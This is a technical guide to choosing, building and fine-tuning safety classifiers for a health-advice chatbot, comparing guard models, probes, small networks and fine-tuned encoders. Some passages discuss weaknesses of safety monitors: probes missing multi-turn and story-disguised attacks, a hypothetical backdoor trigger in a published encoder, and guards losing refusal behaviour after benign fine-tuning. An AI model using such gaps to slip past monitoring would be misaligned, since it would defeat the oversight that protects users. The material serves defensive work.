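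The synthetic examples helped a great deal with rules the model hadn't seen. On a validation set with a different list of categories, a version trained only on the public data had a recall of 46.0% and an F1 of 61.1%. Adding the synthetic examples raised recall to 95.0% and F1 to 84.4%, but precision fell from 90.8% to 75.9%. Blending the weights of both versions with a small share of a general chat model's weights recovered the precision and raised F1 to 88.7%.

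Shieldstral's average F1 on standard text benchmarks was 84.9%, level with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On the final test of unfamiliar rules, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports other guards' scores on the same tests. Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5, which also reasons before answering, got 91.8% on the unfamiliar rules. Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, got 84.0% on the standard benchmarks. Mistral produced all these figures itself and ran gpt-oss-safeguard at its highest reasoning setting.

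The test of unfamiliar rules is probably easier than the health-advice service's problem. Language models wrote the test texts, and the researchers discarded any text if a separate model disagreed with its label, which would tend to remove borderline cases. Ten of the twelve broad classes also had a loose counterpart in the training data.

A classifier with an F1 of around 90% can also raise many false alarms. About 62% of the texts in the validation set violated the rule, and the final model's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged roughly one in eight of the rest. Those non-violating texts were deliberate near misses, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary replies should be far lower.

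The researchers duplicated harmful examples in Shieldstral's training data to balance the classes. Its scores will therefore probably overstate the danger in the health-advice service's traffic until the team recalibrates them, even though Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* calls the scores calibrated.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token, not many more than Shieldstral's 3 billion. Most of the difference in speed should therefore come from gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning, which may run to hundreds of tokens.

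### Why published scores don't settle it

The same model can score well on one benchmark and poorly on another. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 texts. In that test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught only 24.9% of the harmful texts, and 22.0% of the harmful texts about health. Its F1 was 38.0%, less than half the F1 that Mistral reported for it.

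Much of the gap may come from the labels. About 85% of the texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, and the benchmark labeled these harmful if Perspective API gave them a toxicity score above 0.5. A model that follows a written policy won't necessarily flag the same rude language as Perspective, and this one caught just 8.6% of the profanity. That explanation doesn't cover the health texts, which came from BeaverTails and had human labels. The benchmark also tested only prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the model classifies replies.

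The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard won the benchmark with a recall of 84.0%, but it also flagged about 46% of the harmless texts, compared with about 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Harsh and colleagues ranked the guards by recall because they considered misses worse than false alarms. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which they counted as harmful. If they had counted it as safe, the model's recall would have dropped to 46.8% and it would have come tenth.

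*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, advises buyers of clinical tools to look at recall on the harms in their own domain rather than at overall F1. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with Nvidia, which sells its own guard models, and published every prompt it used. The health-advice team should likewise keep the exact policy text with each result, because if a model classifies by reading a policy, changing the policy's wording in effect creates a new classifier.

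### Probes

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. These contain much of the information the model has extracted from the text. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations from one or more layers, while the language model stays unchanged.

The simplest kind averages the activations over all the tokens, multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

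score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the averaged list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives 0.95. To train the probe, the team runs labelled texts through the language model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels. If each token has 4,000 activations, there are only 4,001 numbers to learn.

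A probe costs so little to run because it reuses activations the chat model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running their probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a prompted language model.

To use a probe, the team needs access to the model's activations, and commercial APIs normally return only text. A health-advice service that rents its chat model through such an API therefore can't build a probe on it. The service could run a separate open model over every reply and probe that instead, but it would have to pay to run the second model. A service that runs its own chat model would need to retrain the probe whenever it replaced the model, because the new model's activations would mean something different.

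### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on different kinds of text. These included prompts, mostly computer code, that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Some of these prompts had an attack request inserted. The harmless texts included legitimate security questions, such as how a famous data breach worked.

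They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They chose thresholds to minimize a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss, because real attacks are rare. The table compares a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash with the simple averaging probe and the design they selected.

| Error rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Averaging probe | Selected probe |
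|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 20.7% | 47.6% | 42.5% |
| Weighted error | 2.04% | 6.18% | 2.64% |

The averaging probe missed nearly all the attacks in very long prompts because the harmless code outweighed them in the average. If 20 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt each contribute 10 to the average and every other token contributes −1, the average is still almost exactly −1, which gives a score of 0.27. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a short attack can still raise the score. Taking the highest result also gives harmless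 text more chances to be flagged, and one probe of this kind flagged 82% of the very long harmless prompts.

The health-advice service's replies are far shorter, so averaging would do less damage. We could check whether it did any by using the test set's examples of dangerous advice in long, otherwise sensible replies.

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, a variant of their selected probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, worse than the 2.21% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This contradicts their statement at one point that the variant outperformed all the language models. The margins of error are wide, so "comparable", the word they use elsewhere, is fairer. But the selected probe missed about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as the prompted Flash, which would matter to a service whose users try to evade its safeguards.

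A cascade that passed the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. Google has since put probes that detect cyberattack misuse into its public Gemini services.

A probe is a sensible first classifier to train for a team that already has labelled data and runs its own model. But Kramár and colleagues studied only users' prompts and leave probes on a model's outputs to future work, so a health-advice service that probed replies would be relying on its own test.

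### When to stop

The team should write down its target before seeing any results. Suppose the target is a recall of at least 90% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, each with 95% confidence. A model that caught 190 of 200 dangerous replies and flagged no more than one of 5,000 harmless replies from real traffic would meet it. If a ready-made model does this, it is accurate enough, and the team should train a classifier only if it needs something other than accuracy.

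If a prompted frontier model passed, a small trained classifier would still be faster and cheaper to run on a million replies a day. It would also be more stable, since the provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it, as Google is doing with Perspective. If gpt-oss-safeguard passed, the team can already keep a fixed copy on its own machines, so replacing it with a trained classifier would mainly save the time and computing used for reasoning.

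If Shieldstral passed, the team has less to gain from training its own classifier, because Shieldstral already classifies content in one step and fits on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card. The team has to run it locally, since Mistral offers no hosted version, according to *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*. Training would still make sense if the classifier had to run on an ordinary processor or a user's phone. A probe that passed would need less compute than almost anything the team could train to replace it.

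If no classifier passes, the team should read the mistakes on the development set before training anything. Some will come from gaps in the policy, and adding a sentence may fix them in an afternoon. Others will come from missing medical knowledge. For example, a model may correctly apply a rule against dangerous drug combinations but fail to recognise ibuprofen and warfarin as one. Labelled examples or a model with more medical knowledge should help most with these mistakes, because a longer policy could list the most common combinations but not all of them.

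Meanwhile, the team can deploy the best ready-made model and have doctors check what it flags. The doctors' labels can serve as training data, but only for the kinds of danger the model already detects. The doctors should therefore also label some unflagged replies to questions about doses and drug combinations, where the model's misses are easiest to find.

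## Training from scratch

"Training from scratch" can refer to two different methods, both starting from random weights. The first trains a small network only on labelled safety examples, which takes hours on a single graphics card. The second pretrains a language model on a huge body of unlabelled text and then fine-tunes it on the safety labels, which takes days or weeks on several data-centre GPUs.

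### A small network trained only on labels

To build a small classifier, the team first needs a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, the words or word fragments in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The network stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry and combines the embeddings of a text's tokens into one score. The team trains the network on labelled texts to bring each score as close as possible to the text's label.

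*Tiny-toxic-detector* (Kamphuis, 2024) describes a model of this kind that detects toxic comments. The model represents each token as 64 numbers and passes them through four transformer layers, which adjust each token's numbers according to the other tokens in the text. It then averages the results and converts the average to a probability that the text is toxic. Kamphuis trained it on more than five million labelled texts, using 12 hours of computing on a gaming graphics card.

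The model has 2.1 million weights. Judging by the layer sizes, the four transformer layers hold only about 134,000 of them, and the embedding table holds the rest, more than 90%. Other small networks have similar proportions. An embedding table for 30,000 words, with 128 numbers per word, has 3.84 million weights, and the network has to learn them all from labelled text.

Suppose the health-advice team has 20,000 labelled replies of 150 words each, or three million words. A drug name that makes up one word in a million would appear about three times. A name that never appears would keep its random starting numbers. The network might learn that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, but nothing it learnt about warfarin would carry over to acenocoumarol, a similar blood thinner. Paraphrases cause the same problem, because "double up tomorrow" shares only one word with "take two tomorrow". *Smarter,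 Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) describes ModernBERT, an encoder pretrained on two trillion tokens, in which the same drug name would appear about two million times.

A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit of information, so the team would have at most 20,000 bits from its 20,000 labels to set 3.84 million weights. Pretraining needs no labels because the model learns by predicting words hidden from the text. Hiding 30% of a 150-word reply gives the model 45 words to predict, each from a choice of tens of thousands.

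Millions of labels partly make up for this. Kamphuis reports that the small model scored 90.97% accuracy on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that includes a lot of implicit hate speech, compared with 88.41% for a classifier about 60 times larger based on the pretrained encoder RoBERTa. On comments from a Jigsaw competition, the small model scored 86.98% and the larger one 94.92%. The paper's results section gives slightly different figures for the small model. Kamphuis also benchmarked each version to find its weaknesses and trained it further on those. If these benchmarks included the two tests above, the final scores are somewhat inflated. The model still flags some harmless comments because they contain certain words.

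A doctor who spent two minutes labelling each reply would need about 80 working years to label five million. A team training a classifier from scratch would therefore have to get most of its labels from a larger model. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues did this when they trained two networks that started from random weights, alongside pretrained models, on the same labels.

### Counting words

Logistic regression on word counts is an even simpler classifier. It uses the same formula as the simple probe but replaces the activations with counts of each vocabulary word in the text, so each word has one learnt weight. Many versions also count short runs of characters, which helps with misspellings. Even if "parac3tamol" isn't in the vocabulary, it shares four of its eight four-character runs with "paracetamol".

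A classifier that counts only single words ignores word order. It gives "Take it with food, not alcohol" and "Take it with alcohol, not food" the same score because they contain the same words. Counting pairs of neighbouring words would distinguish them, but each pair is rarer than the words in it, so the classifier needs more examples to learn the pair's weight.

This is also why classifiers based on word counts over-flag. If the dangerous replies in the training set often mention overdoses, "overdose" gets a positive weight. Suppose the weights are 2 for "overdose", 1 for "paracetamol" and 1 for "liver", and the constant is −3. A correct account of what a paracetamol overdose does to the liver then has a sum of 1 and a score of 0.73, even if it ends with advice to call an ambulance.

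Some evidence points the other way. In *ToxCCIn* (2021), a study of toxicity classifiers, logistic regression had the highest precision of the baselines and the lowest recall, perhaps because it relied on racial slurs. I think the two results are compatible. Some toxic comments contain words that harmless comments almost never do, so a high threshold catches those comments and misses the rest. Dangerous medical advice contains few words that harmless advice doesn't. To catch 90% of it, the team would have to lower the threshold until the classifier also flagged much ordinary talk about doses.

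The team should still train this baseline, since it takes only minutes. If a neural network can't beat it on the harmless lookalikes, the network has probably learnt little more than a list of suspicious words. The baseline's weights are also easy to read. If the synthetic dangerous replies tend to begin with "Sure", that word will have a large positive weight, and the team can fix the data before training a bigger model.

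### Pretraining a language model

Pretraining involves the same choices at a much larger scale. For ModernBERT, Warner and colleagues adapted an existing open model's tokeniser, with a vocabulary of 50,368 entries. The smaller version has 22 layers and 149 million parameters. Every third layer computes attention over the whole text, while the others compute it only within a 128-token window around each token, which saves time on long texts. The training data were mostly English web pages, code and scientific papers.

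The model was trained to predict hidden tokens, which made up 30% of each text. To fill the gap in "avoid ibuprofen if you take ___", a model needs some information about drugs. Warner and colleagues used stretches of 1,024 tokens for the first 1.7 trillion tokens of training and stretches of up to 8,192 for the rest. A team that did all this would still have to fine-tune the model on its safety labels, as it would with a downloaded encoder.

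Three groups have published their computing time, all using Nvidia's H100 GPUs. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) describes Ettin, a family of models that reproduces ModernBERT's recipe with public data. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) describes French versions of ModernBERT. For the first two groups, the figures below are the reported running time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

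| Model | Parameters | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, base | 149 million | 1,965 |
| ModernBERT, large (started from the base model's weights) | 395 million | 4,222 |
| Ettin, smallest | 17 million | about 580 for the main phase |
| Ettin, largest (on a third of the data) | 1 billion | about 3,840 |
| French ModernBERT, on a selected dataset | 200 million | 483 |
| French ModernBERT, on the full dataset | 200 million | 1,775 |

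At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the base ModernBERT would cost about $6,000, which is probably less than the doctors' time for labelling 20,000 replies. But that covers only a successful run. Warner and colleagues' first attempt failed because the software didn't shuffle the training texts properly. Their large model later stopped improving for a few hundred billion tokens, so they had to restart from an earlier version with different settings. They also ran many smaller experiments to choose the design. A team without pretraining experience should expect to pay for more mistakes than they did.

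The bigger problem is that the team would gain little. If the health-advice service's replies average 200 tokens, it produces 73 billion tokens a year, and would take 27 years to produce as much text as ModernBERT was trained on. The team would have to make up the difference with the same public text that everyone else uses. Weller and colleagues trained a 149-million-parameter encoder in roughly this way, and it averaged 88.9 on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, compared with 88.4 for ModernBERT. Such similar scores suggest that a team repeating the exercise would end up with an encoder much like the ones it could have downloaded.

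### The model behind Perspective API

Jigsaw had a better reason to pretrain its own model because it had a private collection of about 4.6 billion messages and comments. Lees and colleagues mixed this data in equal parts with multilingual web text. They also wanted one model that could handle many languages, emoji and deliberate misspellings, all of which are difficult for a model with a fixed vocabulary.

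Their model reads text as bytes, without a vocabulary. At each position, it scores blocks of one to four bytes and averages them, weighted by their scores, so it learns how to group characters during training. It then halves the length of the sequence to save time and passes it to an ordinary transformer.

For pretraining, the researchers hid about 15% of each text in stretches averaging 20 bytes and trained a second part of the network, the decoder, to fill them in. They then removed the decoder, added a layer that produces toxicity scores, and fine-tuned the model on 38 million human-labelled comments. Even with its own pretraining, the model needed nearly 2,000 times as many labels as the 20,000 that the health-advice team might have.

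Lees and colleagues fine-tuned several other models on the same labels and compared them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The version they deployed, which Jigsaw had pretrained and which has 268 million parameters, averaged 0.919 over 12 languages. Google's public multilingual model mT5, at about the same size, averaged 0.906. An encoder that Jigsaw had pretrained on the private comments with a fixed vocabulary averaged only 0.840, although it scored highest in English.

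The new model also had a fault seen in classifiers based on word counts. In a test built from sentence templates, it rated harmless sentences containing the Korean or Japanese word for "homosexual" at least as toxic, on the whole, as toxic sentences without the word.

Jigsaw deployed the model for ten new languages in December 2021. It stopped handling access requests in February 2026. According to Perspective API's closure notice, the service will shut down at the end of the year, and customers will get no direct help moving to another one.

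### Would an open encoder do as well?

Some teams want to know everything their model learnt from. That isn't possible with ModernBERT, because its training data aren't public. For Ettin, Weller and colleagues released the training texts, the order in which the models received them, and more than 200 intermediate versions of the models. A team that pretrained its own encoder would know its data no better than Ettin's, since nobody can read two trillion tokens. The small network is the only option whose training data people could read in full, and only if the team keeps the dataset small, which makes the classifier worse.

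Another argument for training from scratch is that random weights come with no licence and no hidden behaviour. Licences are rarely the deciding factor, since some good encoders have permissive ones (ModernBERT's is Apache 2.0). Hidden behaviour is more serious, because whoever publishes an encoder could have trained it to respond to a secret phrase, so that a classifier built on it would pass any text containing the phrase. Random weights can't contain such a trigger, but the model can still learn one from its training text, and a team that pretrains on web pages won't have checked them all. An attacker would also gain less from a compromised classifier than from a compromised chat model, because the classifier can only give a wrong score. I think Ettin's open data is enough protection for most teams, though a team that expects a well-funded attacker may reasonably disagree.

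Unusual scripts and deliberate misspellings provide a stronger case for training from scratch, but the measured advantage is modest. Lees and colleagues replaced letters in English comments with lookalikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". Their 102-million-parameter model beat every other model whenever any letters were replaced, though all the models got worse as the share rose. After fine-tuning on text with 30% of its letters replaced, their model recovered to an AUC of 0.860 and a small mT5 to 0.845. A team can therefore get most of the benefit by adding misspelt copies to its training data. The health-advice service needs even less protection, because its classifier checks replies from a chat model, which normally spells words correctly. For a language that no public model covers, a team may have to pretrain its own model, but it will first have to find enough text in that language.

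The best reason to train a network from random weights is to run it on very small devices. On a desktop processor, Kamphuis's model took 3.8 milliseconds to read 128 tokens and needed 10 megabytes of memory, compared with 65 milliseconds and 593 megabytes for the RoBERTa classifier. However, the model needs custom code to run, according to the *Tiny-Toxic-Detector* model card, and Kamphuis found it harder to adapt to a new use than a pretrained model.

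Pretrained encoders can also be made much smaller. Storing each weight in 8 bits shrank *toxic en*, a toxicity encoder for phones, from about 140 megabytes to 33.5 and lowered its score only from 0.820 to 0.817. At 4 bits the score dropped to 0.733, and the developers rejected that version. The smallest Ettin would take up about 17 megabytes at 8 bits. Embeddings make up 12.9 million of its 16.8 million weights, so cutting the vocabulary from about 50,000 entries to the 10,000 most useful in the team's domain would shrink the model to about 6.5 megabytes, though the team would have to test how much accuracy it lost. Training a network from random weights makes sense on hardware too small even for that model.

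The health-advice service runs on servers, where this matters little. If its replies average 200 tokens, Kamphuis's timings suggest that the RoBERTa classifier would need a little over 0.1 seconds per reply on one desktop processor. A day's million replies would take roughly 30 hours, so two ordinary machines could handle that load.

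## Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on the team's own labelled examples, which mainly have to teach it the policy.

In each training step, the model scores a small batch of labelled replies, and a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels. The training program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. These changes are much smaller than in pretraining, because large ones would overwrite what the model had learnt. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch, and fine-tuning usually takes a few.

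### Choosing the starting model

An encoder is the starting point that needs the least compute. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an encoder of about 0.3 billion parameters on the training data published with WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard. The encoder's average F1 was 87.7% on prompts and 82.7% on replies, compared with 88.0% and 82.4% for WildGuard. On a data-centre GPU, it classified a 64-token text in 26 milliseconds, while an 8-billion-parameter generative guard took 426 milliseconds.

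Starting with a bigger generative model may add little. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives average scores on benchmarks of English replies of 82.0% for a generative guard with 0.6 billion parameters, 83.7% for one with 4 billion and 83.9% for one with 8 billion. But these benchmarks mostly cover harms such as violence, crime and hate, which take less specialist knowledge to recognise than a dangerous drug combination. If a small model's mistakes on the health-advice development set mostly involve unfamiliar drug pairs, a larger model could help more than it did on these benchmarks.

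Encoders also seem weaker on replies than on prompts. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) found that its encoders trailed the best large guards most on replies and on languages other than English. These encoders read at most 384 tokens, so the end of a long health reply would be cut off if the user's question came before it. ModernBERT avoids that problem because it reads up to 8,192 tokens.

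The third option is an existing guard, which Farinhas and colleagues used for MindGuard. It already produces verdicts in the right format and needs fewer examples to learn what a violation looks like in general. However, it has also been trained on its old policy. If the guard flags every mention of an overdose, fine-tuning on the new labels has to correct that as well as teach the rule about doses.

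A team can't tell in advance which of these will perform best. Training a small encoder takes hours, so it makes sense to start with one and try a generative model or a guard model if the encoder misses the target.

### How many weights to change

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. With a common optimiser, it takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the program stores the weight, its gradient and two running averages of past gradients. An encoder with 0.3 billion weights needs about 5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 112 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU can hold.

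Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that cost. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each of the model's large matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

W is a frozen d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k. The team chooses a small rank r, and α sets the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original before the first training step.

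A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, its adapter matrices B and A have 32,768 weights each, and their total of 65,536 is 0.4% of the original. Adapters of that rank on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model like WildGuard have about 21 million weights. A variation called QLoRA also stores the frozen weights at 4 bits each, which reduces them to 3.5 gigabytes for a model of that size.

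The low-rank correction reduces the layer's 4,096 input numbers to 8 and then expands them, so it can adjust the output in only 8 independent directions. That is often enough to teach the model a new verdict. After training, the team can add the correction to W so that the model runs at its original speed, or keep it in a separate file so that it can be removed to restore the original model.

The smallest change is to train only a final layer. If the encoder represents a text with 768 numbers, this layer has 769 weights for each category, including the constant. This is the same method as a probe, and it has the same weakness, because training on the labels doesn't change how the encoder represents a reply. If the encoder gives "take two tomorrow" and "take one tomorrow" nearly the same numbers, the final layer will have difficulty separating them. The method is still a useful baseline, because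 the team can compute the encoder's outputs once and train the layer in seconds.

Full fine-tuning is feasible for a small encoder and should be the default. For a model with billions of parameters, LoRA is the practical choice.

### The training objective

A reply can break several rules at once, so the classifier needs an independent score for each category. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

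loss = −[w · y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, p is the model's score, and w is the class weight, which is 1 if the team doesn't weight the classes. The program adds up the losses across categories. When w is 1, a violating reply has a loss of 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1, so a confident mistake changes the model's weights far more than a nearly correct answer.

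Class weights help when a category is rare. Suppose a training set of 97,000 texts contains 1,300 about self-harm and 95,700 that aren't. The harmless texts outnumber the others by 73.6 to 1, and the model can get a low total loss by giving nearly everything a low score. A common weight is the square root of that ratio:

w = √(95,700 / 1,300) ≈ 8.6

A self-harm text that scores 0.1 now has a loss of 19.8 instead of 2.30. The square root is a compromise, because the full ratio would make the two groups count equally but would also make a single harmless text mislabelled as self-harm count as much as 74 ordinary ones. Either weight inflates the scores, so the team has to recalibrate them before it sets thresholds.

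Weights are optional. Zaratiana and colleagues used none for GLiGuard's harm categories, but they added a term to discourage overconfident scores. Training once with weights and once without takes little extra work, and comparing the two models on the development set will show which is better.

Changing the mix of examples has a similar effect. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe texts made its guard more permissive, moving some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. A team that adds a few thousand harmless replies to fix false alarms should therefore check recall again.

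A generative guard is trained to write its verdict as text, so its loss for each correct token is −ln of the probability it assigns to that token. The team should compute this loss only on the verdict tokens, or the model will also learn to write dangerous replies like those in its input.

### How many labels, and which ones

GLiGuard's main training set has 87,000 examples, GLiNER Guard's has 467,273 and Qwen3Guard's has 1.19 million. All three guards cover many kinds of harm, and Qwen3Guard supports up to 119 languages. A classifier for one rule in one language should need fewer examples, but published learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of labeled examples, are hard to find for safety classifiers.

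The closest evidence comes from *TRACE*, which trained a classifier to find the cause of failures in logs of people and AI controllers working together. Its macro-F1 rose steeply over the first few hundred labelled logs and levelled off near 0.66. Reaching 0.65 took 400 labels when logs were chosen at random and 300 when they were chosen because the classifier's predictions were most uncertain. The task and the kind of model are different, so the absolute numbers don't transfer to medical advice.

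Choosing examples this way is called active learning. For example, suppose a reply is dangerous whenever it recommends more than a certain daily dose of a drug, and the team knows only that the limit lies between 0 and 12.8 grams. A doctor who labels the dose in the middle of the range rules out half of it. Seven such labels narrow the range from 12.8 grams to 0.1. Randomly chosen doses would take on the order of a hundred labels, since most fall far from the limit. In general, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), the number of labels grows with 1/ε for random selection and only with log(1/ε) for active selection, where ε is the error the team will accept.

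Those figures assume a single cut-off and perfect labels. In practice, danger depends on the patient, the other drugs and the wording, and doctors disagree most near the boundary, where active learning selects the examples they label. TRACE's saving of a quarter is probably more realistic than the theoretical saving. Retraining a large model after every label would be slow, so teams choose examples in batches, as MIT CSAIL's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* recommends.

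Google reported a much larger reduction in training data in August 2025, for classifiers that detect unsafe advertisements. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes the steps. A prompted language model first labels a large pool of texts. A clustering program then groups similar texts and finds where positive and negative labels overlap. Human experts label only texts from those overlaps, the team fine-tunes the model on them, and the cycle repeats. Google tracked progress by measuring agreement between the model and the experts with Cohen's kappa.

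According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x*, active learning cut the training data from 100,000 examples to under 500 and raised agreement with experts by up to 65%. That is a little over a 200-fold reduction, so the 10,000 in the headline must refer to something else. The 65% is also hard to interpret without a starting value, because an agreement score (kappa) that rose by 65% from 0.3 would still be only about 0.5. Since experts labelled the selected cases, some of the gain may have come from better labels rather than better selection.

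Still, the method suits the health-advice service. If the doctors labelled a random sample, they would spend nearly all their time on harmless replies. Instead, the best ready-made classifier could score a few hundred thousand replies, and the team could pick 500 from groups in which it flagged some replies and passed others. Two doctors could label these in about 17 hours each. The batch would probably include many near-identical answers about ibuprofen, some safe and some not, which are the examples a classifier needs to learn the difference.

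Selecting the texts that confuse the first classifier misses the mistakes it makes confidently. If it confidently passes every reply that suggests combining ibuprofen with warfarin, none of those replies will be selected. Part of each batch should therefore be drawn at random from questions about doses and drug combinations. The selected texts are also unrepresentative by design, so they can't be used as the test set or to estimate how common dangerous replies are.

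The team can then draw its own learning curve by training on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 of its labels. If the last doubling raised recall by less than the test's margin of error, labelling more examples of the same kind is probably a poor use of the doctors' time. The team might spend a larger labelling budget on examples of a kind of danger that the training set lacks. Labels from a larger model cost much less than the doctors' and may let the team extend the curve to larger training sets.

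### What recent guards changed and gained

Llama Guard (2023) and WildGuard (2024) established the standard method of fine-tuning a general language model to write a safety verdict. More recent guards vary the starting model, the labels and the form of the output.

| Guard | Starting model | Parameters | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 language models | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 1.19 million |
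| GLiGuard | A general encoder | 0.3 billion | 87,000, plus synthetic edge cases |
| GLiNER Guard, compact | A small multilingual encoder | 145 or 147 million | 467,273 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | GLiNER2 Multi, an encoder that reads its label names as input | 209 million | 467,273 |

Qwen3Guard's main change was a "controversial" label for texts that one policy would allow and another would forbid. To find such texts, the Qwen Team split its training data in half and trained two guard models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Both models then labelled the second half, and the texts on which they disagreed became "controversial". The team repeated this with the halves swapped. An operator can treat "controversial" texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

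In a test with the 4-billion-parameter model, the extra label raised F1 on ToxicChat from 71.1% to 80.9% in loose mode, and on Aegis, a stricter benchmark, from 86.1% to 90.9% in strict mode. The headline averages use the better mode for each benchmark. On English prompts, the largest model averages 90.0% this way but only about 86% with either mode alone, which is below the 87.0% scored by PolyGuard, an earlier guard. On replies, it still scores higher than WildGuard in strict mode alone, at 83.6% compared with 79.9%. A team with its own policy can choose the mode fairly by using its development set.

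The streaming version of Qwen3Guard has extra output layers that score each token. Training them requires knowing where in a reply the harm begins. The Qwen Team cut each unsafe reply off after successive tokens and had several language models continue it. They counted the harm as having begun once at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large model also judged the text so far to be unsafe. The streaming version scores about two points lower on average than the generative version, and in a test on 813 replies, its first alarm fell in the right sentence about 86% of the time. The health-advice service could use it to stop a reply before the user reads a dangerous dose.

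GLiGuard takes the names of its labels as input alongside the text and scores all the labels in one pass. According to the developers' post, Newhauser and Zaratiana's *GLiGuard*, an early version confused similar categories such as toxic speech and violence, so they generated extra examples on the boundary between them. The post lists the starting model as an earlier version of GLiNER2, but the paper lists it as DeBERTa-v3, a general encoder.

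GLiGuard and WildGuard nearly tie overall but differ widely on individual tests. On SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot replies, GLiGuard scored 84.5% and WildGuard 64.2%. On XSTest, which tests for overreaction to harmless questions, GLiGuard scored 74.3% and WildGuard 94.7%. The scores for the other guards match the Qwen Team's figures to the decimal, so Zaratiana and colleagues probably reused them. Some of the gaps may therefore come from differences in how the two groups ran the tests.

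GLiNER Guard, from a different group, is the only one of the three with a clear before-and-after comparison. (Minko and colleagues also call it "GLiGuard", which is confusing.) Fine-tuning GLiNER2 Multi on safety data raised its average F1 from 66.6% to 76.9%. More than half of that gain came from one set of multilingual replies, where F1 rose from 29.9% to 58.9%. On the replies in Aegis 2.0, F1 fell slightly, from 75.7% to 74.6%, even though the training data included that dataset's training split. A large gain in average F1 can therefore hide a decline on the kind of data a team cares about.

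### When fine-tuning breaks a guard

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues report in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (AAAI symposium, 2026) that fine-tuning on harmless data can destroy a guard model. They tested IBM's Granite Guardian, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. They trained rank-8 adapters for three epochs, only about 190 updates. Then they gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words that signal a refusal.

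| Guard | Refused before | Refused after fine-tuning | Refused after fine-tuning with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |

The last column shows their remedy. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each guard's activations on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, some of them repeated, and found 32 directions that captured most of the difference between the two groups. During fine-tuning, they penalised movement along those directions:

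total loss = task loss + λ · Σ (Fᵢ · Δᵢ)²

Δᵢ is how far the activations have moved along direction i since the start, and Fᵢ is larger for directions in which the activations are strong. The program raises λ when the task and the penalty pull the weights in opposite directions, and lowers it when they pull the same way.

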